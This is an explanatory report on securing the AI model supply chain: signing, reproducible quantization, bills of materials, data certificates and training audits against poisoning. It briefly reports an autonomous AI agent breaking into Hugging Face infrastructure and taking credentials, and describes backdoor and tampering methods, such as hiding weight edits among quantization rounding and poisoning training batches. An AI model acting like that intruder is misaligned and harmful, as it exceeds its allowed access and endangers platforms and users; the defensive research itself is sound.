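*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%, used signed commits, which show who made each change to a repository. Tools for signing models have improved a lot since then. In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a signing library through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for signatures.

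NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has prototyped signing models automatically when people upload them. Automatic signing could quickly increase the number of signed models, but it would sign backdoored uploads too. Neither example shows how many users check a signature before they run a model.

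Model-sharing sites vary in what they check. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and leaked passwords or keys, while PyTorch Hub does no automatic security scanning or integrity checks. Malware scans check for malicious code, not for behaviour hidden in a model's weights.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Users of a model that its developer had signed could have checked it for tampering without relying on Hugging Face, as long as the developer kept the signing key elsewhere.

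Developers also need to sign everything that affects how the model behaves. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that developers often sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which leaves an attacker free to change those files. Signing and checking the whole release would expose such changes.

A powerful enough quantum computer could forge many of the digital signatures in use today. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to use quantum-resistant signatures for training data.

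### Compressed models break the chain

Many people who run language models on their own computers use quantized versions, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Usually someone other than the developer made these files, and the developer's signature on the original files doesn't cover them. If the person who quantized the model signs the new file, the signature shows who they are, but not that they quantized the original model faithfully.

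In principle, a user could repeat the compression and compare hashes. Software projects already do something similar, and in continuous tests more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, were identical when rebuilt. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Of the 198 that contained model weights, none recorded enough about how the publisher made the file for someone to repeat the process reliably. Only 19 stated which release of the compression software the publisher used.

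Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published information was enough for only one. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched exactly on a standard PC processor. They never found the right settings for the eighth, which came from an older release.

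Without an exact match, a user can't easily tell tampering from harmless rounding differences. In tests, an attacker could hide changes to up to 0.2% of the weights among these differences by scattering them evenly, and the statistical test could miss a targeted edit entirely.

The remedy is a single compiler setting, which made the four tested types of compressed file identical across two kinds of processor, with no measurable loss of quality in the model checked. But even an exact match only rules out tampering during compression. If the original model had a backdoor, the compressed copy may have it too.

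### What suppliers disclose

A bill of materials can't help a buyer trace poisoned data if it doesn't list the data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face had their training datasets listed in the site's metadata.

More popular models have more complete bills of materials. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool filled in each bill from the model's page and scored its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

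| Field in the bill of materials | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The scores are somewhat inflated, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields that the tool always fills in. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text. On the other hand, some fields, such as intended use, were empty for every model, which may be the fault of the tool rather than the models' publishers.

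A dataset's name alone is weak provenance. A bill of materials that lists LAION-400M without hashes doesn't show which pictures the developer received, and the expired-domain attack depends on different users receiving different pictures. A buyer would also need the download date and the file hashes.

Large companies that have promised more transparency don't appear to disclose more about their data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on how well their makers documented them. Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored 45.1% on training and data, while those that hadn't scored 51.2%. This may be because a larger share of the second group's models have public weights.

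### Can a supplier certify clean data?

The joint sheet advises buyers to "strongly consider requiring" a formal certificate from dataset and model suppliers that their systems are free from "known compromised data". A supplier could meet this condition by checking its sources against a list of poisoned files and domains, if somebody kept such a list. The certificate would not cover undiscovered poison.

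The agencies ask more of dataset compilers, who should certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material at the time of publication. Nobody can honestly guarantee this for a large collection from the web, because the available filters miss poison even in small datasets and each relies on assumptions that an attacker can try to violate. Compilers can keep a promise qualified by "to the best of their ability", but it is of little use to a buyer who wants to know whether the data is clean.

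A supplier could more usefully certify its own work by stating where the data came from and when, providing the hashes, naming the filters it used, and reporting how much planted poison those filters caught in tests. A buyer could verify some of these statements and compare them with another supplier's. A certificate might also make the supplier liable for false statements, which would encourage care. None of this stops a malicious supplier from signing a false certificate.

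### Tracing poison after an attack

Provenance records become more useful once somebody has found a backdoor. Suppose a red team discovers that a certain phrase makes a language model write gibberish. The developer can search its training text for the phrase and, if it recorded the source of every document, see which websites the poisoned documents came from. It can then remove everything from those sites and retrain the model. This is much harder if the trigger is a topic or a style, because there is no fixed phrase to search for.

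The joint sheet recommends keeping this record in a signed ledger where people can add entries but can't change old ones. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and if the ledger fails its check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data. The ledger could expose an employee who altered the data after collection. It wouldn't reveal poison in the first version, but it would help investigators trace that version's source.

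Tracing can also start from the data. If a public dataset is found to be poisoned, everyone who uses a model trained on it needs to know. In a conference talk, Maruseac (2025) presented this as a goal that developers could reach by combining signatures, model documentation and bills of materials.

Current records are so sparse that a search would miss many of the affected models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face named their base model. Some of the others have no base model because their makers trained them from scratch, but few models declare their datasets either.

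### Proof that the training was honest

Signatures and records don't expose a trainer who lies about the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) addresses this with a "proof of training transcript", in which a developer reports the data, settings and intermediate weights of a training run and a verifier checks that the report is genuine. It also suggests that developers use a known algorithm to generate a model's starting weights from a short number. This could help against the hidden backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, since one of their constructions depends on tampering with the random numbers.

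Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, tested a way to check training as it happens. The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights, and the trainer performs one step of training on a batch of examples. The auditor then does the following:

1. Take the data and settings that the trainer claims to have used.
2. Repeat the step, but update only the last layer or last few layers of the model.
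3. Compare the result with the trainer's weights for those layers.

The auditor accepts the step if

$$\left\|W_{\text{auditor}}-W_{\text{trainer}}\right\|_2<\epsilon$$

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε allows for the small differences between honest runs. If the trainer secretly added poisoned examples, the weights should differ by more than ε. Because the auditor updates only part of the model, checking a step can take as little as a third as long as training it.

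The tests covered four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. When 10% of a batch was poisoned to make a model refuse ordinary requests, the attack success rate ranged from 16% to 56%. Checking only the last layer revealed this amount of poison in three of the models. In the fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, that check failed until half the batch was poisoned, but adding a few more layers improved detection. The method also caught a trainer who secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps.

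An attacker may need much smaller doses of poison than these. A single poisoned document of the kind Souly and colleagues used would make up less than 0.1% of a batch of two million tokens. Seddik and colleagues didn't test such small amounts, and they covered only fine-tuning. Their method requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer, and it doesn't suit adapters, which usually leave the last layer unchanged.

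An honest developer whose data an outsider had poisoned would also pass, because the auditor would repeat the training on the same poisoned data and get the same weights. The scheme therefore suits a company that wants to check its own staff or a contractor. Someone who downloads a finished model has neither the training data nor the intermediate weights, so they can't repeat any of the training steps.
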